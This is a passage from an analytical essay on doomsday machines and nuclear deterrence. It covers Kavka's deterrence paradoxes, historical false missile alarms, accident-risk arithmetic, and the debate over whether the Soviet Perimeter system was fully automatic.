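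Kubrick adapted the film from Peter George's novel *Red Alert*. Schelling had complained in 1960 that analysts were leaving accidental war to novelists, who had written more explicitly about how it might happen. Kubrick also talked with Kahn and read *On Thermonuclear War* closely, taking from it the machine's name, its computer and its automatic trigger. In the film, Strangelove says that he commissioned a study of such a device from the "Bland Corporation", a joke about RAND, and concluded, as Kahn had, that it was not a practical deterrent. In 1965 the reviewer in The New York Review of Books described Dr. Strangelove as an invented Kahn.

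### Doing without the machine

Schelling took his example of commitment without a machine from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives always carries a bomb and keeps his hand on the detonator. He could choose not to press it, but the London police leave him alone because they believe he would if they tried to arrest him. He says they believe this only because of his character.

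Perhaps a government could make its threat believable by meaning it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka showed how strange this would be in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He wrote that a defender whose threat seems doubtful can hand over control to a machine or to people eager to punish the offence. If neither is available, the defender can try to turn himself into someone who would retaliate.

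Kavka described what he called a Special Deterrent Situation. A nation believes, correctly, that

- it probably has to intend to harm innocent people in retaliation if it is to prevent a terrible and unjust attack;
- this intention would very probably prevent the attack;
- the harm it threatens is no greater than the harm of the attack, or about as great;
- if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

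The nation cannot bluff, because its enemy would probably find out through leaks or spies. Kavka also assumed that when enormous harm is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, at least if this prevents serious injustice and carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

Three paradoxes follow. The first is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most people believe that it is wrong to intend to do something wrong, which Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle. For example, a man who plans a murder seems just as bad if his victim dies of a heart attack before he can commit it. But an intention to retaliate is unusual because it can deter the enemy from attacking, in which case it is never carried out. Kavka thought the principle fails here because it ignores this deterrent effect.

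The second paradox is that a rational and morally good person cannot form the intention to retaliate, even though it would be right to form it. To intend an act rationally, a person must be moved by reasons for doing it, and here he knows that the reasons against it are conclusive. He can swear to retaliate, but he knows he would have no reason to keep his word. Kavka later gave a simpler example, the toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money whether or not you drink it. At midnight you would know that you will have no reason to drink it the next afternoon, so it is hard to see how you could intend to. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* discusses a related argument, that rational agents cannot intend to retaliate if they cannot want senseless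 revenge.

The third paradox is that such a person ought to try to corrupt himself. He might enter a re-education programme, hoping to come out valuing revenge above innocent lives. Kavka answered the obvious objection, that bluffing would be better, by saying that the person could do both and keep bluffing if the corruption failed. Kavka also gave a version that fits governments better, in which leaders are already willing to retaliate and it may be wrong for them to reform.

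Kavka's argument is strongest as an argument about logic, and he admitted that few real cases would meet all his conditions. Bluffing is usually a promising way to deter an attack, and if Bundy was right about existential deterrence, a government does not need a firm intention to use its weapons.

The argument also fits a doomsday threat badly, because the threatened harm would far exceed the harm of the attack. Suppose an attack would kill 200 million people and has a 20 per cent chance of happening without any threat. The expected toll is 40 million. If ordinary retaliation would kill another 200 million, threatening it saves lives on average as long as it cuts the chance of attack below 10 per cent. A threat to kill all three billion people alive in 1960 would have to cut the chance below about 1.3 per cent. Kavka's own example may have the same problem, since he says that the nation's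 retaliation might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

### Is it rational to carry out a threat that was rational to make?

The philosopher David Gauthier denied that there was any paradox. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), he argued that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when the threat fails.

In the two-move game, suppose that a sincere intention to destroy both countries would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance that the challenger acts anyway. The threatener's expected loss is then 1, compared with a certain loss of 10 if it does not threaten. The threatener has already counted the possible disaster in deciding that the policy is worthwhile. According to Gauthier, someone who accepts deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require".

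If Gauthier was right, rational governments would not need a doomsday machine, because a challenger who knew that the threatener reasoned in this way would expect retaliation. But the threatener would have to lose 1,000 instead of 10 for a benefit it could no longer get, since the challenger would already have acted. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if precommitment guaranteed that the retaliator would carry out its threats. Such a guarantee would again require a doomsday machine or something like it.

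Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he said that his argument sometimes departed significantly from the 1984 paper. According to MacIntosh, the 1984 theory was supposed to make it rational to carry out both assurances and threats, while the 1994 theory makes it rational to carry out only assurances.

The difference is clearest when we compare keeping a commitment with never having made it. If two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest, the one who is helped first still gains from the agreement after he returns the help. A threatener that carries out a failed threat loses 1,000, whereas it would have lost 10 without the threat.

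In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to act on it. He saw no inconsistency, because forming the intention and later retaliating are separate acts that can be judged differently. He wrote that "the sad thing" is that the right act might cause the wrong one.

Lewis considered one more point in Gauthier's favour. To give yourself an intention, you would have to give yourself a desire that would move you to act on it. Acting on that desire would then be rational, since it would get you something you wanted. Lewis replied that the act would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy the implanted desire while wrecking almost everything else you cared about.

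| | Forming the intention to retaliate | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier in 1984 | Rational | Rational |
| Kavka and Lewis | Can be right | Wrong |
| Kenny | Wrong | Wrong |

The last row gives the view of the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who applied the Wrongful Intentions Principle to nuclear deterrence and condemned both the act and the intention to carry it out.

The disagreement between Gauthier and Lewis matters to an enemy because Lewis's answer to the paradox does not make the threat more credible unless the threatener has really changed what it wants.

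Lewis called the paradox "good fun for philosophers" and said it had nothing to do with American nuclear deterrence. After a nuclear attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, how many weapons the enemy had yet to fire, or which way the winds were blowing. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining missiles or stop the war, or it might be useless. Retaliating would be a terrible gamble, but it could be right. Leaders could therefore intend to retaliate only if it was right, and Lewis thought even that prospect would frighten any enemy enough to deter an attack.

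Lewis's answer to the paradox does not work for a doomsday weapon. Nobody could think that killing everyone might save what was left of the country, so the leader would know in advance that using the weapon served no purpose. A world-destroying device under human control is thus a much purer case of Kavka's paradox than the real arsenals Lewis was defending. An automatic device avoids the paradox, as Lewis noted of automatic retaliation in general, because nobody has to form an intention to retaliate. But it also means that nobody can later decide to do the right thing, so the whole moral responsibility falls on the people who install the machine and leave it on.

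### Threatening the innocent

Many people think nuclear deterrence is wrong even if it keeps the peace, because it threatens retaliation that would kill huge numbers of people who had no part in the attack. Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions*, cites Kenny as arguing that because using the weapons would be wrong, threatening to use them is wrong too.

In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny considered people who agree that all-out nuclear war is immoral but still defend keeping the weapons. Some say that a limited use might be legitimate, for example against military targets. Others accept that any use would be wrong and want the weapons only as a deterrent. A doomsday machine has no limited use, so its owner cannot rely on the first defence. The second position would be easiest to defend if the machine were a dummy. A fake that the enemy believed in would deter just as well and put nobody in danger,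 but it would fail as soon as somebody revealed that it was fake.

The builder of an automatic doomsday machine hopes that it will never go off, but he has designed it to kill everyone if the enemy attacks, and its power to deter depends on that design. Defenders might say that he only accepts a risk and never intends to kill anyone. Kavka distinguished two kinds of risk. Someone who drives a sick person to hospital too fast deliberately risks killing a pedestrian, while a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang risks becoming a deliberate killer. The builder fits neither case, and looks more like someone who sets a lethal trap than like a reckless driver.

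The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence as a whole to preventing road deaths over a holiday weekend by tying a baby to every driver's front bumper. The scheme would save lives but still wrong the babies. Kavka thought that views which rule out such schemes whatever the results gave too little weight to human happiness, especially when the stakes are enormous. He also thought that a purely utilitarian view gave too little weight to character and intention, and he said he saw no entirely satisfactory solution.

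Lewis put great weight on results, but he still thought useless retaliation would be wicked, partly because it would hit the wrong people. He saw most Soviet citizens as victims of their government who obeyed it out of fear, so he did not consider them suitable targets for American revenge. A doomsday machine would kill them, the citizens of every neutral country, and any survivors in the country it was supposed to protect.

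## How much does the chance of an accident count against it?

Whoever installs a doomsday machine has to decide in advance what will count as an attack, because nobody can check the evidence when it arrives. The owner wants the machine to go off after every real attack, since an enemy who found a way around it might risk attacking, but never at any other time. These two aims conflict when the evidence is uncertain. Making a smoke detector less sensitive so that it ignores burnt toast, for example, also makes it more likely to miss a real fire.

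Operators of the American missile warning system dealt with this problem daily. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) wrote that the sensors had to catch every launch without overwhelming operators with irrelevant signals, and that this balance was a continuing problem. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conference calls about odd signals and sensor adjustments, and another 147 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Four events led to a higher-level conference, which could bring in the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level conference, which would have included the president.

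A sensitive alarm is acceptable in an ordinary arsenal because it only leads people to talk, but in a fully automatic machine it would set off the weapon. A machine that fired whenever American officers called the higher-level conference would have gone off four times in eight months, once because the Soviet Union had launched four real missiles in a training exercise.

If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even when the equipment is very good. The better a doomsday machine deters attacks, therefore, the more likely it is that any alarm that sets it off is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and produces one convincing false alarm every ten years, and that the chance of a real attack is 1 per cent a year. Over a thousand years there would be about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones, so about ten in eleven alarms would be false. If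 the machine reduced the chance of attack to 0.2 per cent a year, 98 per cent of the alarms would be false.

### Five false alarms

Whether an automatic trigger would have fired in a real false alarm depends on the evidence it used. It might react to radar and satellite warnings of incoming missiles, or it might wait until it detected nuclear explosions, like Kahn's machine with its threshold of five. The table lists five of the best-known false alarms. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks.

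| Date | What the warning system reported | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A massive Soviet attack, picked up by a radar at Thule in Greenland | Radar echoes from the rising moon |
| 9 November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet attack, on NORAD's screens | Software that simulated an attack reached the live displays |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Anything from 2 to more than 2,000 Soviet missiles | A faulty chip put 2s where there should have been zeros |
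| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles, picked up by Soviet satellites | Probably reflected sunlight |
| 25 January 1995 | One missile off Norway, perhaps from an American submarine | A scientific rocket sent up to study the northern lights |

The Thule alarm came in the same year as Kahn's book. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says that the new radar reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. NORAD called Greenland to have someone check the radar, Scripps News reports. Accounts differ on what settled the matter. Time, describing a television reconstruction, wrote that the computers could show neither where the objects had come from nor where they would land. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular-history article from Today I Found Out, says that Slemon, the officer in charge, asked where Khrushchev was and learned he was at the United Nations in New York.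 A trigger that relied on the radar's reported certainty would have fired. Designers could have prevented this by requiring predicted impact points, if they had thought of it, but they would have been less likely to include a check on Khrushchev's whereabouts.

In November 1979, a false missile warning on NORAD's screens led ten American fighters to take off, along with the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles, and blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the tape story a distortion. Test software had somehow got into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could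 reproduce the failure. A doomsday machine triggered by NORAD's screens would have fired, but one connected directly to the radars and satellites would not have, because they detected no missiles.

The faulty chip of June 1980 was in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at SAC, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. The duty controller ordered the crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

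Officers at all the command posts soon concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers. Three days later NORAD ran the same set-up again to find the fault. The false numbers came back, and SAC sent its crews to their planes again. An automatic trigger that relied on NORAD's messages could have fired on either day.

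The best-known story about American false warnings comes from one of these alarms. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom, who said that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, to 3 June 1980. June seems to fit better, because SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles at about half past two in the morning on 3 June. Brzezinski was wrong for several minutes, and the time it took to check the warning kept him from calling the president.

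The Soviet alarm of 1983 came when U.S.-Soviet relations were very tense and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at an early-warning bunker near Moscow, had about ten minutes to decide whether the alarm was real, according to Russia Matters, a website on relations between the two countries. He reported it as false. He later said he did so mainly because a real American attack would have used far more than the five missiles the system showed, Physics Today reports. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. A doomsday machine with Kahn's threshold of five would have gone off if it had been set to count approaching missiles instead of explosions.

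Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of the 1995 alarm. The rocket's path resembled that of an American submarine missile, and Russian planners feared that a single high explosion might blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rated the danger 3 out of 10 and thought officials might have staged the briefcase scene a day later. A trigger designed to respond to a single blinding shot would have fired, though one that required many missiles would not have.

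### Waiting for explosions

No nuclear bomb exploded in any of these cases, so a trigger with its own explosion detectors would not have fired, which counts in favour of Kahn's design. Governments act on warnings largely because they want to launch their missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. A doomsday machine that could survive an attack would not need to hurry.

Both superpowers saw the value of waiting for proof. From 1961 to 1967 the United States ran a network of sensors to confirm whether nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory or at its radar sites abroad. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, the network would help avoid launching missiles by mistake. Podvig says that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory, so he sees no way that the 1995 alarm could have led to a launch. Chatham House,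 by contrast, writes that the 1983 alarm could "very easily" have resulted in nuclear war, since both arsenals were close to hair-trigger alert. Podvig's account is more persuasive because it is based on how the Soviet and Russian system worked. Several layers of command also stood between Petrov and anyone who could order a launch.

Explosion detectors can still mislead. According to a second-hand story from a man stationed at Thule, a B-52 crashed near the base and broke the bomb alarm's cable, and the alarm sent the United States a false report of a nuclear explosion. On 3 June 1980, according to a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, one display showed 220 missiles that "had already impacted". A machine that relied on such messages would have received false reports of explosions as well as launches.

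A fail-deadly machine treats a loss of contact as a sign of attack, so it can respond to a broken line as if a base had been destroyed. On 24 November 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, a communications failure led the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) to order a worldwide alert, and crews rushed bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs to the runways. The alert lasted four minutes, and SAC's commander, General Power, did not notify the president because he suspected a fault in the warning system.

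A trigger that responds to explosions would also fire after real explosions that no government had ordered. A rogue commander who fired six missiles would exceed Kahn's threshold. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the machine works as its builders intended when it fires after a rogue general orders an attack.

### Have the safeguards worked?

Many officials took these episodes as proof that nuclear forces were safe. Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, wrote that the Berlin alert had exposed a flaw in communications but also shown that the safety devices worked. Hart and Goldwater likewise said of June 1980 that the electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it", and the country had never been close to starting a nuclear war. Brown told Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert,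 but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, still uses the senators' findings to answer critics who say that land-based missiles are on a hair trigger.

Some researchers have supported this confidence, based on studies of what they called high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their view, that organizations "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". On this view, backup systems, training and a strong culture of safety can make an organization more reliable than any of the people in it.

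The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, so that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called such accidents "normal", even if they are very rare, because they result from how the system is built.

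Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, using declassified archives, and found more support for Perrow's. His abstract *Limits of safety* gives three reasons. Extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several parts to fail together, tight coupling spreads failures quickly, and the interests of people inside an organization limit what it learns from its mistakes. The June 1980 alarms fit this pattern well. The false numbers appeared in messages sent to check that the lines worked, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds. Sagan also thought that false alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a real Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

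Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that findings about high-reliability organizations apply well to complex, high-risk systems.

The absence of any accidental nuclear war so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the risk were 5 per cent a year, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of going 50 years without an accident. It would take about 3,000 accident-free years to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 0.1 per cent a year. Schelling made a similar point about taking risks in a crisis, writing that surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to decide that the game is safe.

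Perrow's theory partly supports Kahn's view that his machine would be less accident-prone than the alternatives. A single device has fewer parts that could fail in unexpected combinations than thousands of missiles and bombers, although sensors all over the country would add some complexity. But the machine would be as tightly coupled as a system can be, because nothing could stop it from destroying the world after a false signal.

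People can add to the danger too. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already judged the warning false. Three days later, SAC sent its crews to their planes although everyone knew that NORAD's equipment had sent false numbers on 3 June. But both sides in the dispute over safeguards agree that human judgment stopped the alarms. Officials who say the system worked are mostly praising that judgment, which a doomsday machine would remove.

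### What a small yearly risk adds up to

A risk that looks negligible in one year grows if the machine stays on for decades. If the chance of an accident is *r* each year, and the years are independent of one another, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

An illustrative accident risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives about a 5 per cent chance of an accident over 50 years, and a risk of 1 per cent a year gives about a 39 per cent chance. In the earlier game, installing the device was worthwhile only if the chance of its ever going off was below about 0.9 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, the total chance passes that limit within ten years.

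The machine's defenders can reply that not building the machine is risky too, since it might prevent a war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the machine there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war that kills a quarter of humanity. The machine cuts that chance to 0.2 per cent, but it goes off in any war. It also has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of going off by accident.

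| | Chance of disaster each year | Share of humanity killed | Expected loss each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the machine | 1% | 25% | 0.25% of humanity |
| With the machine | 0.3% | 100% | 0.30% of humanity |

The machine makes a disaster 70 per cent less likely but still does more harm on average. Based on the 1960 population of three billion, the expected toll would be 9 million deaths a year with the machine and 7.5 million without it. Over 50 years, there would be a 39 per cent chance of at least one terrible war without the machine, and a 14 per cent chance that everyone dies with it.

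The accident risk decides the comparison, because without it the expected loss with the machine would be only 0.20 per cent a year. The two options have the same expected loss when the accident risk is 0.05 per cent a year, or 1 in 2,000. The result also depends on how many people an ordinary war would kill. If it killed half of humanity, the expected loss without the machine would be 0.5 per cent a year, and the machine would look clearly better. The chance of an accident is therefore not a decisive objection by itself. But a builder would have to know that the risk was below 1 in 2,000 a year, and no one could learn this from experience with the machine.

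The calculation also understates the case against the machine because it treats the death of everyone as exactly four times as bad as the death of a quarter of humanity, even though the survivors of an ordinary war could rebuild.

### Accidents, decisions and a threat left to chance

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, objected to the way people talked about accidental war, writing that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm leads to war only if a government responds by attacking, and it will feel pressure to attack if it thinks it would lose its weapons by waiting. Besides preventing accidents, governments therefore need forces that can survive an attack, so that they can wait and find out what has happened.

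Schelling distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air might cause more crashes but could still make accidental war less likely, because leaders who know that some of their bombers are safe from attack need not act on the first ambiguous signal. The enemy then has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can be calmer too.

By this standard, a doomsday machine has one advantage. An enemy could gain nothing by striking first, and the owner would not have to rush to use other weapons before losing them. But Schelling's argument depends on someone making a decision after the accident, and the machine removes that decision. He thought that after an accident or a third party's mischief, each government might reassure the other that it was not treating the incident as an attack, but such reassurance would make no difference to an automatic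 device.

Schelling also saw that the danger of accidents could deter. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is not entirely under the threatener's control. If the Soviet Union causes a crisis, both sides put their forces on alert, and the chance of a false alarm or a misunderstanding rises. Soviet leaders who believe that no American president would choose to start a nuclear war over Berlin may still hesitate, because war might come without anyone choosing it.

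Schelling's example was two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more convincing, because the danger is real and neither of them fully controls it. He described the brink of war similarly, as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery rather than the edge of a cliff from which a leader decides whether to jump.

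It can make sense for a threatener to run a small risk of destruction that it would never choose outright. In the two-move game, it would not choose to lose 1,000 to avoid losing 10, but it might accept a 0.5 per cent chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 5, if this would make the challenger withdraw. The challenger faces the same risk, and after several such rounds its gain of 10 is no longer worth the danger. Either side may back down first, so Schelling called such contests a war of nerves. If the threatener has misjudged its opponent, both will probably survive the mistake. Schelling gave the example of threatening an enemy with a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. If the enemy went ahead anyway, he wrote, "we can hold our breath and have nineteen-to-one odds" of escaping it.

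A crisis deters because its danger rises when the enemy advances and falls when he withdraws. Kahn's machine lacks this advantage. It does nothing until the enemy crosses the line and then kills everyone, so he cannot feel the danger growing and turn back. The chance of a malfunction does not deter him either, because it is present however he behaves.

Someone could try to build a machine with this advantage. As an illustration, Schelling imagined a little black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance of provoking total war each time. Its owner tells the Russians that the box will keep running until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it sooner. Schelling pointed out that with such a device, too large a threat defeats its own purpose. The danger begins as soon as the owner switches the box on, and it may start a war while the Russians are still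 getting ready to comply. If the box would kill everyone instead of starting an ordinary war, the daily chance would have to be much smaller for it to be worth running. Two nuclear powers in a crisis already face a shared risk without a new machine.

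## Has any state built one?

There is no good evidence that any government has built the automatic, world-destroying weapon Kahn described. The Soviet Union came closest to making retaliation automatic. Its engineers designed a system that would have launched the country's missiles even if nobody was left to give the order. In the mid-1980s the armed forces put into service a version called Perimeter, in which a few officers apparently still made the final decision. No real weapon has been able to destroy the world. Even the promoters of Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that journalists often call a doomsday weapon, claim only that it would wreck an enemy's coast.

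### The fear behind Perimeter

Both superpowers worried about decapitation, but Soviet control of nuclear weapons made the danger worse. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book Podvig edited, the Soviet Union left the launch decision to so few people at the top that it might have been unable to retaliate if an attack had destroyed the central command post and killed the leaders.

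Those leaders did not want to make the decision either. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) includes a general's account of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev was briefed on a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industry. When his staff asked him to push a button, he trembled and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Konstantin Chernenko, Soviet leader from 1984 to 1985, spent much of his time in office in a hospital bed.

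American policy then gave Soviet leaders more to fear. David Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief of the Washington Post who wrote the history *The Dead Hand* (2009), described the sequence in an interview with Daily Kos. In 1980 President Carter signed a secret directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership a target, and senior officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. NATO was also preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. In the third quarter of 1983, the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry held about twenty meetings on the Pershings and none on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

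These events can explain the project's urgency but not its origin. Research on Perimeter began in 1974, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that draws heavily on Hoffman's book. Beudot also mentions that in exercises, many Soviet officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to confirm it was real. A system that sent the order straight to the missiles would not depend on these officers.

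### How it worked

Perimeter did not include a new bomb. It was a way of ordering the launch of ordinary missiles after the people who normally gave the order were dead. The fullest public accounts date from 2009 and come from Hoffman and from Nicholas Thompson, then an editor at Wired magazine, who explained the system in an interview published by KPBS (2009). Put together, they give this sequence:

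1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, which gives advance permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find any, the system tries to contact the leadership. If someone answers, it does nothing more.
4. If nobody answers, the power to launch passes to three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground.
5. If the officers act, command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles, which can fire without their own crews.

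The system needs both explosions and lost contact, so a false report of approaching missiles or a broken telephone line would not be enough to set it off. It is normally switched off.

The Soviet command rockets worked. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an unremarkable test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explained that the General Staff had sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which ordered a command rocket to launch. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

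### Did anyone build the automatic trigger?

The dispute is about whether the Soviet Union ever replaced the officers in the fourth step with a machine. Some of the confusion comes from the name "Dead Hand", which many writers use for Perimeter as a whole and others use only for the fully automatic version.

Much of the testimony comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officials. Sovietologist's *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009) quotes the 2006 blog post in which Podvig gave his view.

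| Date | Witness | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | General Varfolomei Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces | An automatic Dead Hand is "in place", and nobody needs to push a button |
| September 1993 | Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who said his team had designed the trigger | Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and it "was never realized" |
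| October 1993 | Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer at the Brookings Institution | The doomsday system exists, and it is automatic apart from mechanical steps by a small team |
| 2006 | Pavel Podvig | The Soviet Union never built the automatic machine, and Perimeter is something quite different |
| 2009 | Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who worked on Perimeter, and David Hoffman | Officers in the bunker make the final decision, and the Soviets dropped plans to do without them |

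Korobushin is the best witness for the automatic trigger, because he had been responsible for the control systems of the missile forces. He said that the system would launch every remaining missile even if an attack had destroyed all the command centres and killed all the leaders. But he was answering a question about PD-59, and wanted to show that an American attack on the leadership "would have been futile". A Soviet general had an obvious reason to tell an American that. The published record is also a summary written from notes, and its wording changes from what the system would do to what it "would have" done. Korobushin was also asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, and he replied that it was not on and was for use only in a crisis.

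Nine months later, Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he had briefed his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry, and that both had approved the design. Surikov said Akhromeyev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general Akhromeyev trusted. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had described as finished a system that he had helped to stop. Surikov's account deserves weight because an engineer would normally like to say that his invention went into service. But someone else might have revived the idea without his knowing.

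A third insider, General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped work on them. But several other people interviewed for the same study said the automatic trigger was deployed, for use only in crises.

The most useful evidence is a 1985 internal memorandum on ways to make Soviet strategic forces more effective, written by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department responsible for the military industry. He complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which he considered extremely important militarily and politically. The top command would activate the system in a crisis, and Belyakov added in parentheses "with a notification to the adversary".

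Belyakov would hardly have pressed for a system that his country already had, and someone in his position should have known whether it did. The Soviet Union had tested Perimeter the year before and, by Beudot's account, put it into service in 1985, so the memorandum is strong evidence that the deployed version was not fully automatic. The memorandum can't show whether a fully automatic version followed, but Akhromeyev, whom Surikov blamed for the rejection, remained chief of the General Staff until 1988, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

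Blair disagreed with the sceptics less than his article's title suggests, since he too thought that people staffed the bunker. He thought they would carry out certain mechanical procedures, while Yarynich thought they could refuse. The 1984 test cannot settle which of them was right, because the General Staff started it and nobody in the bunker had to decide anything. Cornwell (1993) reported in *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave* that when Blair published his claim, other specialists thought it unlikely but by no means impossible, and the Pentagon had no comment.

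According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the designers originally planned for Perimeter's command rockets to launch by themselves if the leadership had switched the system on and then sent no order to stop within a set time. "By all indications" the Soviets never deployed it that way, partly because of the danger that nobody would be able to stop it. Soviet officials seem to have reached the same objection that Kahn raised to his own machine.

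The sources for the sceptical view are not fully independent, because Hoffman and Thompson both relied on Yarynich, and the chapter's notes cite his articles along with Blair's book. But the memorandum, Surikov and Danilevich back the same view independently of him. The evidence best supports the conclusion that Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic trigger and some officials wanted it, but the military leadership deployed Perimeter with people in the bunker. Some Western studies still describe the system as automated. According to a 2016 RAND report available from Russia Matters, it allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, but that would be true of Perimeter even if officers made the decision.

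The officers bring back the two-move game, because they would have to decide in their bunker whether to launch after the war was already lost. Beudot quotes Yarynich's description of the crew as a "last layer of sanity". Yarynich thought they might not launch, because there would be no point if half the globe had already been wiped out. Hoffman expected a well-drilled crew to launch. Nobody knows which of them was right. An enemy who had known about Perimeter would have had to guess what the crew would do, as it would with a president.

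### A secret that deterred nobody

The Americans could not even guess, because they had not heard of the system. George Shultz, who was secretary of state when it went into service, was never told. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) quotes James Woolsey, a former CIA director, as telling Thompson, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that". Belyakov's parenthesis made the same point as Dr. Strangelove, that a doomsday machine cannot deter anyone if it is secret, but his superiors told nobody about the system.

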